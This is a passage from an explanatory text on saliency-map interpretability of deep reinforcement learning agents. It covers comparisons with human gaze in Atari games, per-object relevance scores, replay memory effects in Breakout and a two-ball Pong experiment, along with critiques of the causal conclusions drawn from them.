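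During training, the similarity of saliency maps to human gaze rose together with game score, with an average correlation of 0.81, but any two measures that rise during training will be correlated. A comparison of already trained agents avoids this problem. It included DQN, two other Q-learning algorithms (C51 and Rainbow), A2C and two evolutionary algorithms. Across five games, agents whose maps were more similar to human gaze also tended to score higher, with an average correlation of 0.63, though this does not show that attending to the same things as people improved their play.

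Guo and colleagues also used human gaze to diagnose mistakes by examining the frames just before a PPO agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the saliency maps were less similar to human gaze than usual, which the researchers took to mean that the agent had failed to notice important objects. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps were more similar than usual, so the researchers concluded that the agent had noticed the danger but chosen badly.

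The second pattern has a simpler possible explanation. When a ghost is about to catch Ms. Pac-Man, the player's gaze and the agent's map may both concentrate on the small area around Ms. Pac-Man and the ghost, whatever the agent does next. Comparing these frames with equally dangerous ones that the agent survived would show whether the similarity is related to the mistake.

A difference from human gaze is not necessarily a fault either. In Breakout, the maps of agents with a discount factor of 0.9 mostly marked the ball, while the maps of agents with a discount factor of 0.9999 mostly marked the number of lives left. People rarely look at that number because they can remember it. The discount factor is part of the definition of a Q-value, so changing it should also change which objects a DQN's map highlights.

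### Measuring maps object by object

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* measures how much saliency falls on each object, without using human gaze. The brick-recolouring test on Breakout agents comes from this paper.

The measurement takes two passes of relevance propagation. The first divides the network's output among the 512 hidden units, and the researchers keep the units that account for 90 per cent of the total. The second traces each of those units back to the screen. The score of object o is

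h(o) = the average over all frames of Σ Rₖ · Rₖ(o), with the sum over the selected units k,

where Rₖ is the unit's relevance to the output and Rₖ(o) is the fraction of the unit's own relevance that falls on the object. Suppose one unit has a relevance of 3, with 80 per cent of it on the ball, and another has a relevance of 1, with 20 per cent on the ball. The ball scores 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.6 out of 4, or 65 per cent.

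Reducing each map to a few numbers makes it possible to compare groups of agents statistically. The researchers trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on each game. Agents trained with the same algorithm had much more similar scores for the objects than agents trained with different ones. On a scale from 0 (no separation between algorithms) to 1 (complete separation), separation ranged from 0.80 to 0.93 across the four games.

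The researchers could then look for the cause of a difference. DQN and QR-DQN learn from a memory of past play, while A2C and PPO do not. Increasing a DQN's memory from 100 steps to a million raised the bricks' share from about 25 to 60 per cent in Breakout. Agents with smaller memories also coped better when the bricks changed colour. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and each average covers only three agents.

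Another experiment used A2C agents in a custom Pong game with two balls. In one version, the second ball had no effect on the reward. In the other, the agent gained a point for hitting it and lost one for missing it. The agents' saliency maps highlighted the first ball more when the second had no effect on the reward, and the second ball more when it did. The researchers then ran 100 trials in which an agent could reach either ball but not both, and the agents mostly chose the ball their maps highlighted more. Swapping the balls' colours made no difference.

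The researchers attribute the different maps to the different rewards. But their appendix describes another difference between the versions, which is that the second ball bounced off the opponent's paddle in one and passed through it in the other. The cause of the different maps is therefore uncertain. The maps still agree with the agents' choices, which supports using the maps to predict behaviour in this game.

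Averaging over many frames and agents keeps a researcher from basing a claim on one striking map, but it does not correct a bias that every map shares. Doubling the size of the ball in the researchers' Pong game raised its share of the saliency even before training. For A2C and PPO agents, SmoothGrad gave the bricks in Breakout more weight than other methods did. The frames also have to show every object without overlaps, which can exclude the moment when the ball hits the paddle.

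The results also depend on which objects people label. Gaps in the Breakout wall, distances and speeds get no score unless someone labels them. The maps could therefore show that an agent relies on the bricks without showing whether it has learned anything about tunnels.

For a DQN, the object scores also mix the state value with the choice of action, because the last hidden layer feeds every Q-value. Recolouring the bricks showed that they affect play, but not how much of their share of the saliency comes from that effect. Repeating the measurement with the chosen action's advantage as the target would help separate the state value from the choice of action.
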